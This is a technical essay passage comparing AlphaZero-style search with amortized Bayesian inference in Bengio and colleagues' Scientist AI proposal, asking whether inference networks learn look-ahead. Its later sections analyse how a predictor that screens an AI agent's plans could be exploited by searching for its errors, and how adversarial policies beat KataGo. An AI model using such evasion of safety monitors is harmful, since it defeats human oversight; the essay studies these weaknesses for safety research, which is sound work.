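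McAlinn and Takanashi point out that the scale of the weights also differs. Probability theory fixes the scale of a likelihood, but someone must choose the scale in a decision posterior. In AlphaZero it depends on a constant set by the designers and on the length of the search, since $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Frankston and Howard give the example of two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one winning 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If the constant is 1 and the prior treats the machines equally, the exact solution gives the worse machine 11 percent probability after 100 simulations and 1.2 percent after 10,000. More computation therefore sharpens the search's target, whereas a posterior sharpens only with more evidence, and extra computation only helps a network approximate it.

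### A moving target and a fixed one

Game training repeats the improvement, with each search starting from what the network learned from the last. If the values in the three-option example never change, and the network learns each target perfectly, the probabilities develop like this:

| Rounds | Prior times weight | AlphaZero's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.50, 0.22 | 0.29, 0.50, 0.20 |
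| 3 | 0.05, 0.79, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.78, 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01, 0.91, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.90, 0.08 |

Both versions approach certainty on the second option. That is the goal in a game, where the second move is the best one, but it would be a mistake in inference. Suppose the weights are the likelihoods of a witness's statement. Five updates would be right if five independent witnesses had made the statement, but with only one witness they count the same evidence five times. The correct answer remains (0.28, 0.50, 0.22), and further training should only bring the network closer to it.

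Real game training is less regular than the table because the values also change between rounds. In a toy game from Frankston and Howard, the player can go left for a reward of 1 or go right to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. An untrained network gives every option equal probability and estimates the value of the second position at 0. Their search runs 1,003 simulations, enough to examine the second choice, where it puts 99.6 percent on the reward of 2. Going right is therefore worth about 1.98, and it gets 98.4 percent at the first choice. A search too short to examine the second choice would rely on the estimate of 0 and favor going left. The target for the first choice would then reverse once the network learned the second position's value.

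The value of a move therefore depends on how well the player will choose later. If the player chose at random after going right, that move would be worth only −0.5. But likelihoods stay fixed as the network gets better at inference, so the probability that rain makes the grass wet remains 0.90.

Leela's training targets came from an earlier model's searches, which did not respond to Leela's progress, so a moving target doesn't by itself explain why Leela looks ahead. But those searches already favored strong moves, partly because of what would follow them. A fixed target can evidently produce look-ahead if it reflects good play later in the game. The fact that a posterior stays fixed is therefore weaker evidence against look-ahead than it may seem, and the target's content probably matters more than whether it changes.

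In practice, Scientist AI's target might not be completely fixed either. A theory's posterior probability depends on the likelihood of the data under that theory, which is usually impractical to compute. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference network could estimate this likelihood. The network would then help produce the target it learns from, much as AlphaZero's does. They expect this to favor theories that are easy to calculate with, so for large molecules the system would use approximations from chemistry rather than the equations of quantum physics.

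As the estimates in this loop improve, the target should approach the posterior determined by the prior and the data, whereas AlphaZero's target moves towards winning play. Until the estimates are good, though, the network's errors can affect its own target.

### Does a unique answer rule out hidden influence?

Bengio and colleagues also consider it a safety advantage that the posterior is a single distribution. In their 2025 paper, they argue that if several answers to a question were equally correct, the system could choose among them without penalty, and a hidden agent could use that freedom to influence the world. In the 2026 version, they formalize this by requiring the training loss to be zero when the network gives the exact posterior for every permitted question, and positive otherwise.

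There is often more than one way to win a game. If two moves both force checkmate, a player can divide the probability between them in any way and still win. Suppose the weights in the example were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Repeated updates would then take a network from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.625, 0.375, 0), and from (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to (0.375, 0.625, 0). Both results are optimal, and only the starting point determines which one the network reaches. In Bayesian inference, hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well also keep their original ratio, but that ratio comes from a prior the designers specified rather than from a network's random starting parameters.

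But targets outside inference can be unique too. As Frankston and Howard note, AlphaZero's penalized target is unique in each round, and McAlinn and Takanashi show that the best decision posterior is unique under their axioms. In these problems the penalty guarantees a single solution, whatever the rest of the objective rewards. In a position with only one winning move, the optimal policy is also unique, and it selects the winning move. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on what the unique answer contains. The prior and the evidence determine a posterior, with no term for what happens after someone reads it. Because that posterior is the unique optimum, the network cannot depart from it without increasing its loss.

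Uniqueness also doesn't determine how the network reaches its answers. One network might compute the posterior with fixed rules of thumb and another by searching internally, but if they give the same answers, they have the same loss. So even perfect training would fix only the network's answers and leave open whether it searches.

The 2025 paper acknowledges that the training objective does not determine a unique answer when the condition is impossible. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the condition, such as wet grass, so an impossible condition means dividing zero by zero, and any answer satisfies the objective. Bengio and colleagues respond that users should ask only consistent questions.

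In the 2026 paper, conditions are expected to be statements in conjunctive normal form, which are groups of "or"s joined by "and"s. Deciding whether such a formula is consistent is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in all cases. One of the proposal's safety measures could also lead to impossible conditions. To stop the system from influencing events, a user can ask what would happen if its answer were deleted before anyone saw it. If the training data rule that scenario out, the answer is undefined. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could check whether releasing the answer would do harm, but that would help only if the question put to the second copy had a well-defined answer.

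An improbable condition still has a unique posterior, but the model may not learn it accurately. If the condition comes up once in a billion training examples, a badly wrong answer adds only about a billionth to the average loss. The 2026 paper therefore requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, which should help with the questions the designers think to include.

### Networks that fall short of the optimum

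The more serious limit of the uniqueness argument is that it describes a network with exactly zero loss, which no real network of this kind will have. A small average error still allows large errors on some questions. Suppose a network's cross-entropy exceeds the minimum by an average of 0.001, measured with natural logarithms. If its other answers were perfect, then on about one question in 145 it could output a 1 percent chance of harm where the true posterior is 10 percent.

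A network can also miss a whole group of good hypotheses. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare training to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where a peak may remain undiscovered unless the searcher visits every place. If a network in the three-option example never tried the second option, it could settle on 0.56 for the first and 0.44 for the third. These are in the right proportion to each other, so a loss that tested only the options the network had proposed would be zero, even though the missing option has half of the posterior probability. To reduce this risk, Bengio and colleagues would supply the system with all existing scientific theories, though they accept that better ones could remain undiscovered. For errors in the probabilities, they recommend estimating how large the errors could be and blocking actions more readily when the estimate is uncertain.

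The 2026 paper offers two replies. One concerns the limit of unlimited training, in which the network approaches the posterior and so becomes safe, provided that decisions based on the exact posterior would be safe. The other is meant to hold at every stage of training. It groups possible networks into bands with similar loss and bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous one:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

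$R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction in any band. Assuming $C$ is finite, the proof takes a few lines, so the main question is whether $R$ and $C$ are both small.

Bengio and colleagues think $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a system that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

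The independence of the errors is the doubtful part, because a single tendency in a network can cause many errors in the same direction. For example, Leela's tendency toward safe play, which nobody specified, seems to have pulled the network away from its target in the same direction on thousands of puzzles.

That doesn't refute the bound, because playing safe presumably helped Leela match its target in ordinary positions. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in their training would directly reward underestimating harm, so this habit could spread only if it were accidentally linked to something the training does reward. $C$ measures how strong such links can be. They concede that neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice. Searching for dangerous networks could show that a proposed value of $R$ is too low, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that the value is right.

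## Can sampling from a posterior require look-ahead?

Sampling from a posterior can require look-ahead when the explanations are large. A network has to put together a large explanation, such as a causal diagram or a written theory, piece by piece. The right first piece depends on how the rest can turn out, just as the value of a chess move depends on the moves that can follow it. A short list of explanations, such as the possible causes of wet grass, doesn't require look-ahead because the complete explanations are all there from the start.

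### A tree with four explanations

The wet grass shows this with only two pieces. A sampler first states whether it rained and then whether the sprinkler was on. Each finished explanation has a score, its prior times its likelihood, scaled here to give whole numbers (which differ from those in the earlier example):

| First piece | Second piece | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rain | sprinkler on | 4 | 4/14 |
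| A: rain | sprinkler off | 4 | 4/14 |
| B: no rain | sprinkler on | 6 | 6/14 |
| B: no rain | sprinkler off | 0 | 0 |

A program that looks for the single best explanation chooses branch B (no rain), because its best completion scores 6, while the best completion of branch A (rain) scores 4. A correct sampler chooses A with probability 8/14, or 57 percent, because the explanations with rain account for 8 of the 14 points. After A it includes the sprinkler half the time, and after B it always includes it. If it tossed a coin at both steps, a quarter of its explanations would contain neither rain nor a sprinkler and so couldn't explain the wet grass.

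Both programs need information about the second piece before they choose the first. The maximizer needs the highest score in each branch, and the sampler needs the sum of the scores. Each sum here has two terms, but with thirty yes-or-no pieces, each sum at the first step would have more than 500 million. This is the same summing problem as in the denominator of Bayes' rule, but it now comes up at every step.

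### How a GFlowNet learns the sums

In a GFlowNet, these sums are the "flows" that give the method its name. It is as if 14 litres of water entered at the top of the tree and divided at each branch, so that every finished explanation received as many litres as its score. The flow $F$ is 8 at A and 6 at B, and the sampler chooses each next piece with probability equal to its share of the water.

Nobody computes the flows by adding up the finished explanations. The network estimates them, and training penalizes estimates that don't fit together. Jain and colleagues give the condition that every step from a partial object $s$ to the next one, $s'$, should satisfy:

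$$F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s')$$

$P_F$ is the probability of choosing that step, and the flow $F$ of a finished object is its score. Suppose an untrained network estimates the flow at A as 5 and divides it evenly. The condition compares 2.5 with the true score of 4, so training raises the estimate. As the estimate approaches 8, the step that leads to A no longer satisfies the condition, and training corrects that step too. Training thus passes information about finished explanations back through the tree. After training, the network can return 8 for A without visiting either of its completions.

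The other factor, $P_B$, divides the flow of each object among the routes that lead to it. A sampler can assemble the same molecule from its fragments in many orders. If it didn't account for this, it would produce a molecule with six routes three times as often, relative to its score, as one with two. In a tree, each object has only one route, so $P_B$ is always 1.

### Sampling as a reinforcement learning problem

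Ordinary reinforcement learning can't produce such a sampler, because the policy that collects the most reward makes the same choice, or nearly the same choice, every time. A variant called entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable choices, so the agent maximizes its expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved that training a GFlowNet with a fixed $P_B$ is an entropy-regularized problem with $\lambda = 1$, in which the agent receives $\log P_B$ for each step and the logarithm of the score at the end. Earlier work had established the link only for trees, where the rewards for individual steps are all zero.

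The four explanations make this easy to check. After choosing rain, the agent can expect a final reward of $\log 4$ whichever way it settles the sprinkler, and tossing a coin earns an entropy bonus of $\log 2$. Together they come to $\log 8$. After choosing no rain, it has only one sensible continuation, which is worth $\log 6$ and earns no bonus. The values of the two branches are therefore the logarithms of their flows. In general, with $r$ as the reward for a step,

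$$V(s) = \log \sum_{s'} \exp\big(r(s,s') + V(s')\big)$$

This is the "soft" form of the Bellman equation, which in ordinary reinforcement learning takes the maximum over next steps instead of the log of a sum. The coefficient $\lambda$ connects the two. In a tree, changing it from 1 has the same effect as raising every score to the power $1/\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Effective scores under A | Effective scores under B | Probability of A |
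|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 6, 0 | 57% |
| 1/2 | 16, 16 | 36, 0 | 47% |
| 1/4 | 256, 256 | 1,296, 0 | 28% |
| 1/10 | about 1 million each | about 60 million, 0 | 3% |

Only the first row gives the posterior. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the agent becomes a pure maximizer and always takes B. Tiapkin and colleagues also show that at $\lambda = 1$, an agent's shortfall from the best achievable value equals the KL divergence between its distribution over routes and the correct one, so the agent achieves the best value only when it samples routes correctly.

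The equivalence is also useful in practice. A standard algorithm for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning was competitive with the usual GFlowNet losses on several tasks, including building molecules from fragments. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model as a GFlowNet to fill in missing text, using an objective they equate with one from entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. For example, the sentence missing between "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry" might be about catching a mouse. Whether "She caught" is a good opening depends on how likely the sentence is to end with something a cat can eat.

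Hu and colleagues used the same method to sample reasoning steps between a question and its answer. On the harder arithmetic problems of the kind used in training, with a calculator available, their model scored 75.4 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for PPO, a common reward-maximizing method. They attribute such methods' weakness to a tendency to settle on one kind of answer. So the sum can be the better training target even when only the final answer matters.

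### Tree search that adds up

If the sums play the role that values play in a game, a tree search should be able to estimate them. DeepMind researchers Buesing, Heess and Weber (2019) describe one that does, called TreeSample, in *Approximate Inference in Discrete Distributions with Monte Carlo Tree Search*. It fixes one variable of a hypothesis at a time and explores the tree much as AlphaZero's search does, and it can also use a neural network as a guide. The main difference is how it passes results back up the tree. A game search that concentrates on the best continuation ends up valuing rain at about 4 and no rain at about 6, while TreeSample adds the continuations together and gets 8 and 6.

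Unlike AlphaZero, TreeSample uses visit counts only to help decide where to search next. It computes probabilities from the estimated sums, so a branch can receive many visits because it is uncertain without those visits raising its probability.

Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, took the remaining step towards AlphaZero by training a GFlowNet on the results of such a search. They tested it on a four-dimensional grid with high-scoring regions near the corners and wide low-scoring areas between them. The network learned to match the correct distribution from fewer samples when its targets came from tree search, even if it ran without search afterwards. Searching at run time as well gave the best results.

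This experiment shows that training can be search distillation and amortized inference at once. Someone could train an inference network almost exactly as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, with sums in place of winning chances. But the experiment doesn't show that the resulting network looks ahead, because Morozov and colleagues measured only the accuracy of its samples. *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery* (2025) also combines the two methods, but it uses visit counts and average rewards to push the sampler towards high-scoring objects, which makes it more like game search.

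### Steering a draft

Statisticians arrived at the same sums from another direction. Sequential Monte Carlo is a method that keeps a set of partial explanations, extends each of them by one piece, and then copies the promising ones and drops the rest. The trouble is knowing which ones are promising before they are finished. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to estimate this. Its output is called a twist function, and the ideal twist is the average final score of a partial text if an ordinary language model were to finish it:

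$$\psi^*(s_{1:t}) \propto \sum_{s_{t+1:T}} p_0(s_{t+1:T} \mid s_{1:t})\,\phi(s_{1:T})$$

Here $s_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $p_0$ is the language model, and $\phi$ is the score of the finished text. If a coin toss replaces the language model in the wet-grass tree, the ideal twist is 4 for rain and 3 for no rain, the same ratio as the flows of 8 and 6.

When $\phi$ is the likelihood of some evidence, the ideal twist is the probability of that evidence given the partial explanation. For the branch with rain, it is the probability that the grass is wet given that it rained, when the state of the sprinkler is unknown. This is an ordinary forecast, and it doesn't assume that the later pieces will be chosen well. Yet Zhao and colleagues show that when $\phi$ is the exponential of a reward, the logarithm of the ideal twist is, up to scale, the value function of an agent with an entropy bonus. They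 compare the twist to a critic, the part of a reinforcement learning system that predicts future reward. The same quantity can therefore be described equally well as a forecast or as the value of an action.

The mathematics of steering is therefore present in posterior sampling. What differs is the thing being steered. Jain and colleagues point out that a GFlowNet's actions don't happen in an external environment but are part of the sampler's internal computation. Adding "rain" to an explanation changes the draft and leaves the weather alone. The later steps that matter are the remaining pieces of the same draft, and the score at the end depends on how well the finished draft fits the prior and the evidence. (Whether that could still amount to agency is a separate question.)

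This difference comes from the choice of score, and the algorithm doesn't enforce it. Jain and colleagues describe GFlowNets that build molecules in proportion to how strongly they should bind to a protein. Zhao and colleagues use twists to make a language model produce undesirable text for safety testing. The same framework covers training chatbots on human preferences when the score measures what people like. In all these cases the steps still take place inside a computer, but the score favors drafts with some useful or desired property, which may have nothing to do with whether they are true.

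### Depending on later steps without representing them

These sums are needed even without reinforcement learning. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain rule of probability alone to convert any distribution over whole sequences exactly into a rule for choosing the next token. The rule scores each token by adding its immediate contribution to the log of the summed weights of everything that can follow, which has the same form as the soft Bellman equation. A network trained by plain next-token prediction on samples from a posterior therefore has the same target probabilities as a GFlowNet for that posterior.

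Lowering a language model's "temperature", a simple way to make its output less random, shows what goes wrong if one ignores later steps. Suppose one favors high-scoring explanations by squaring their scores, as in the second row of the table above. The squares add up to 32 for rain (A) and 36 for no rain (B), so B is now more probable. Lowering the temperature instead squares the probabilities at each step, so the first comparison is between 64 and 36, and A is still clearly more probable. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ in general. Squaring the scores of whole explanations, which is the correct procedure, requires a sum over all possible future completions, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) emphasizes, while the step-by-step version needs only the model's existing probabilities.

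It is less clear how much the difference matters in practice. Karan and Du approximated the correct procedure with MCMC and report large gains in mathematics, coding and science, close to those from reinforcement learning. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found no gain with another model, which solved 10 percent of 90 competition mathematics problems with either ordinary sampling or MCMC.

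Even so, a network may not need to look ahead to sample correctly, because it can learn the right probabilities for the first piece without representing the later ones. If 8 of every 14 training explanations for wet grass begin with rain, the network can learn to begin with rain 57 percent of the time without representing the sprinkler. The correct probability depends on what can follow, but training may already have reduced that dependence to a number or a rule of thumb.

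In chess, rules of thumb evidently left enough errors for look-ahead to be worth learning. An inference network could benefit similarly if small changes in the evidence alter which completions fit, because a rule that considers only the first piece of an explanation will then often be wrong. Look-ahead would add little if the pieces are nearly independent. So I expect learned look-ahead to depend more on the structure of the explanations than on whether the training method is called inference or reinforcement learning.

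### A single probability in one pass

Scientist AI has one part that generates theories and another that answers questions about them. The first may have to build its output step by step, but the second can return a single number, such as the probability that it rained. When it does, the network can't look ahead to its own later outputs because there are none.

Such a network can learn from simulated cases, as the one that inferred the weather from wet grass did. Jain and colleagues extend this method to any average over a huge set of possibilities that one can sample from. They train the network to predict the contribution of a randomly drawn possibility with as little squared error as possible. The prediction that minimizes this error on average is the average contribution.

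But the average may still be hard to get right, especially when the posterior is narrow, meaning that very few explanations fit the evidence. Suppose a program picks a random 20-bit code, scrambles it by a publicly known rule and prints the result, and each printout could have come from only one code. Before anyone sees the printout, the probability that the code's first bit is 1 is 50 percent. Afterwards it is either 0 or 100 percent, and finding out which may require finding the whole code. Answering the same question for each of the 20 bits would reveal the code, so asking for one probability at a time doesn't make the problem any easier.

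*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) uses an example like this in its proof. Producing a code together with its scrambled version is easy, so a simulator can supply unlimited training examples. Recovering the code from the scrambled version is hard if the scrambling rule is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Gupta and colleagues prove that if such functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume, then in some cases no fast method can sample accurately from the posterior, even though sampling without evidence is fast.

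Under a somewhat stronger assumption, no general method can do much better than rejection sampling, which draws codes at random until one matches. For a 20-bit code, that takes about a million attempts on average, and for 40 bits, about a trillion. Sequential Monte Carlo would need an impractical number of partial candidates, and having an accurate twist function for the first bit would amount to already knowing that bit.

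Training does reward a network for finding the code. If it answers 50 percent every time, its average cross-entropy is 0.69 per question, and it could bring this down to zero by always finding the right code. That gives a narrow posterior some power to produce internal search, but only under two further conditions:

- *There must be no shortcut.* If the rule merely flips every bit, only one code fits, but the network can flip the bits back without trying any candidates.
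- *The search must fit inside the network.* With a good scrambling rule and a long code, no search that a single pass could carry out would succeed, and the network would do best to keep answering 50 percent.

Internal search is therefore most plausible for moderately difficult problems, where a network can check a few candidates and no simple rule identifies the right one.

Amortization also moves much of the search into training. Bengio notes in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference* that a GFlowNet needs an exploratory policy during training to find the regions that contain good hypotheses. Once it has found some, it may be able to guess where others are. Jain and colleagues give the example of high-scoring regions at three corners of a grid, which suggest a fourth at the remaining corner. Such a guess replaces a search, but it relies on a regularity that a well-scrambled code doesn't have.

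### The best explanation and the average

Even a network that searches for explanations may not be doing what a chess program does. In the wet-grass tree, the best single explanation is that it didn't rain and the sprinkler was on, yet rain is more probable than not. In a more extreme case, where one explanation without rain scores 6 and a thousand different explanations with rain score 1 each, the best explanation has a posterior probability of only 0.6 percent. A network that based its answer on that explanation alone would wrongly give a high probability to no rain, whereas even a rough sample of the others would give nearly the right answer.

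With the hidden code, only one term contributes to the sum, so computing the average and finding the best explanation are the same task. Most real questions presumably fall between these cases, with a few groups of good explanations that the network must find and then weigh against each other.

This affects what counts as internal search. A network that averages may generate and score candidates, but it then adds them up in proportion to their scores and discards none that fit. A sampler selects one at random, with the correct probabilities. Only a maximizer always keeps the candidate with the highest score. Training on the exact posterior penalizes an inference network for behaving like a maximizer wherever maximizing and the posterior give different answers, but they hardly differ when the posterior is narrow.

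## What does an opponent change?

A chess program differs from both the maximizer and the sampler in the wet-grass tree, because it makes only every other choice. Suppose the four scores are payoffs in a game: 4 and 4 in branch A, 6 and 0 in branch B. The first player picks a branch, and then an opponent who wants a low payoff picks the second step. Branch A is now worth 4 and branch B is worth 0, since the opponent will never allow the 6. Game theorists call this way of valuing moves minimax:

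$$V(s) = \max_a \min_b V(s_{ab})$$

Here $s_{ab}$ is the position after the player's move $a$ and the opponent's reply $b$, and the value of a finished game is its payoff. In this tree the sampler also favors A, with 57 percent, but that is a coincidence. If the 0 in branch B becomes a 3, the sampler leans towards B and the game player still takes A:

| Rule | A (4, 4) | B (6, 0) | B (6, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
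| Maximum | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimum | 4 | 0 | 3 |

In a longer game, maximum and minimum alternate until the game ends. A move's value depends on the opponent's best reply, and the value of that reply depends on the best answer to it. Claude Shannon described the full procedure for chess in 1950, in a passage that *Solving chess* quotes. It lists every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then works backward. With Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves per position, three moves by each side give 729 million lines. AlphaZero's search only approximates this procedure. It picks the opponent's moves by the same rule as its own but with the values reversed, so its simulations concentrate on the strongest reply they find, and the move's average value falls towards the minimum.

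A sampler that misses an explanation underestimates the branch's sum, whereas a player who misses a reply may overestimate the move. One refutation among thirty replies is enough to make a move bad, so the player has to account for all of them, but the sampler can ignore any continuation that fits the evidence badly.

### How hard are the two problems?

Complexity theorists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with their size. A small formula shows what they are comparing:

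$$(a \text{ or not } b \text{ or } c) \text{ and } (b \text{ or } d)$$

Each letter is true or false, and someone or something sets them in alphabetical order. The answer depends on who:

| Who sets the letters | Question | Answer | For large formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player sets all four | Can the formula come out true? | Yes | NP-complete |
| Coin tosses set all four | How probable is that? | 10 in 16, or 62.5% | #P-complete |
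| A player sets $a$ and $c$, coins set $b$ and $d$ | What is the player's best chance? | 75% | PSPACE-complete |
| A player sets $a$ and $c$, an opponent sets $b$ and $d$ | Can the player force it? | No | PSPACE-complete |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and #P contains the problems of counting those solutions. PSPACE contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is as hard as any other problem in that class. Most theorists believe that the problems in the table get harder from NP to #P to PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

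Go belongs with the last row. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980) that finding the winner of an arbitrary position on an $n \times n$ board is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. They turned formulas into Go positions in which a large white group must escape through a network of corridors. One player chooses the direction at each junction, just as one player sets each letter in the formula. Wolfe showed in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* (2002) that the problem stays this hard when the board has split into separate areas, each with a small game tree. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that perfect play takes exponential time in chess on $n \times n$ boards if no rule limits the length of the game.

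Inference belongs with the second row. Its standard test case is the Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each variable's probability once its direct causes are known. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof works because a network can encode any formula, so computing its probabilities reveals whether the formula can be true. Approximation doesn't help in the worst case. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, even guaranteeing an error below 0.5 is NP-hard, although always answering 50 percent guarantees an error of at most 0.5. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, found that approximate counting stays intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula he studied.

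One kind of approximation does make the problem easier in theory. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty et al., 2019) argues that counting to within a percentage error becomes simpler for a computer that can use a solver for NP problems. In that sense, approximate inference is closer to repeatedly searching for explanations that fit than to adding them all up.

The third row comes from Papadimitriou, who introduced "games against nature" in 1983. The opponent in these games moves at random rather than trying to win, yet several natural problems of this kind are also PSPACE-complete. So a game can be in the harder class without a hostile opponent. In both of the last two rows, the player must choose, see what happens and choose again, and a good plan has to cover everything that might happen in between. Ordinary inference has no such alternation, since all the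 evidence is available before the calculation starts.

These results have limited implications for trained networks. Lichtenstein and Sipser point out that real Go has a finite board, so a huge table could in principle hold a winning strategy, and that their proof does not directly apply to games that start from an empty board. Fraenkel notes that even moderately sized nim, a game of taking objects from piles, has more possible moves than chess, yet has a simple winning rule. For Bayesian inference, Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that their hardness result requires probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Huggins explains that they also found a fast randomized method for Bayesian networks whose probabilities don't vary too sharply with the causes.

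If the usual conjectures hold, worst-case hardness implies that a network with a modest amount of computation per answer must get some large problems wrong. It doesn't imply that the network will search, since some problems, like the long scrambled code, are too hard for any search that fits inside a single pass.

### An opponent that improves with the learner

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. Early on, both sides play almost at random, and any trick that one side discovers is immediately available to the other. A trick stops working once the network has learned the answer to it, so the network keeps facing an opponent of its own strength. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, explain that this looked like a route to robust play because idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game like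 Go, that means a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

They tested this hope on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves, instead of looking for the opponent's best reply as a minimax search would. This method is right for a known opponent with known weaknesses but poor against any other.

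The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9 percent of its games after training with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo. When Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, a new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect the threat of capture until it was too late to save the ring. This attack won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, although both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

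KataGo's developer and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defenses. KataGo's official training began to include positions from the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer. New ring attacks beat all of them:

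| Defense | Attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses did help. In *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Defending against one *fixed* attack also took little compute, and in the nine-round experiment the defender soon beat each known attacker more than 95 percent of the time. But what it learned didn't carry over to rings that differed slightly, in ways that hardly matter to a human player.

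In August 2026 Ke Jie, the professional player who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that the way to beat the best programs is to play like a fool. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that people can now win this way even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Ordinary good play is much less effective. A month earlier the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he was given a two-stone head start (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). That head start was worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026).

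Short look-ahead may be part of the problem. A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the newer attacks delay the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee. This fits two of them, which work when KataGo searches 512 positions per move and become less effective as it searches more. It doesn't fit the ring attack well, because that attack still works against very deep search. KataGo seems to misjudge whether the ring is safe, and more search can't easily correct the error because it relies on the same misjudgment at the end of every line. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning rarely sets up the positions that would expose the error.

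Training against an opponent provides less than the minimax formula suggests, because KataGo learned to answer only the replies that KataGo would make. Those replies are demanding, but KataGo still learned from an average over the games that training happened to produce. An inference network also learns from an average over its training cases, so the two kinds of training are more alike in this respect than their ideal targets are.

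### Who would exploit an inference network?

If an inference network misjudges one question in 10,000, its error rate will stay about the same as long as questions arrive as they did in training. But a person, unlike the weather, can search for the questions it gets wrong. Suppose a predictor screens an AI agent's plans and wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who can submit 10,000 different harmful plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent. Someone who can first test the plans on a private copy of the predictor will know which one to submit. Wang and colleagues gave their adversary this kind of access to KataGo's network, which it could run on any position but couldn't see inside.

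Such an attack requires only ordinary mistakes in the predictor, not hidden agency. It challenges the argument by Bengio and colleagues that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, because an attacker who chooses the questions can supply the coordination even when the errors are scattered and unrelated. How much this weakens their bound depends on whether its definition of a dangerous predictor already accounts for hostile users.

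Designers could respond by training the network on questions that an automated attacker has found. The network would then train against a changing opponent, but a milder one than in Go. The attacker would change which questions come up but not their correct answers, whereas a stronger opponent in a game changes the value of a move.

### Does look-ahead need an opponent?

Learning to plan doesn't require an opponent, since the Sokoban agents learned to do it in a single-player game. This is consistent with complexity theory, because Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the formula game (Bush et al.). Long chains of irreversible moves are apparently enough to make a puzzle that hard without an opponent.

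The chess evidence supports the same conclusion. An opponent adds the need to compare several replies to the *same* move, and nobody has shown that Leela does this. So the lack of an opponent is a weak reason to expect inference networks not to look ahead, but a better reason to expect that any look-ahead they learn will not be a search for the worst case.

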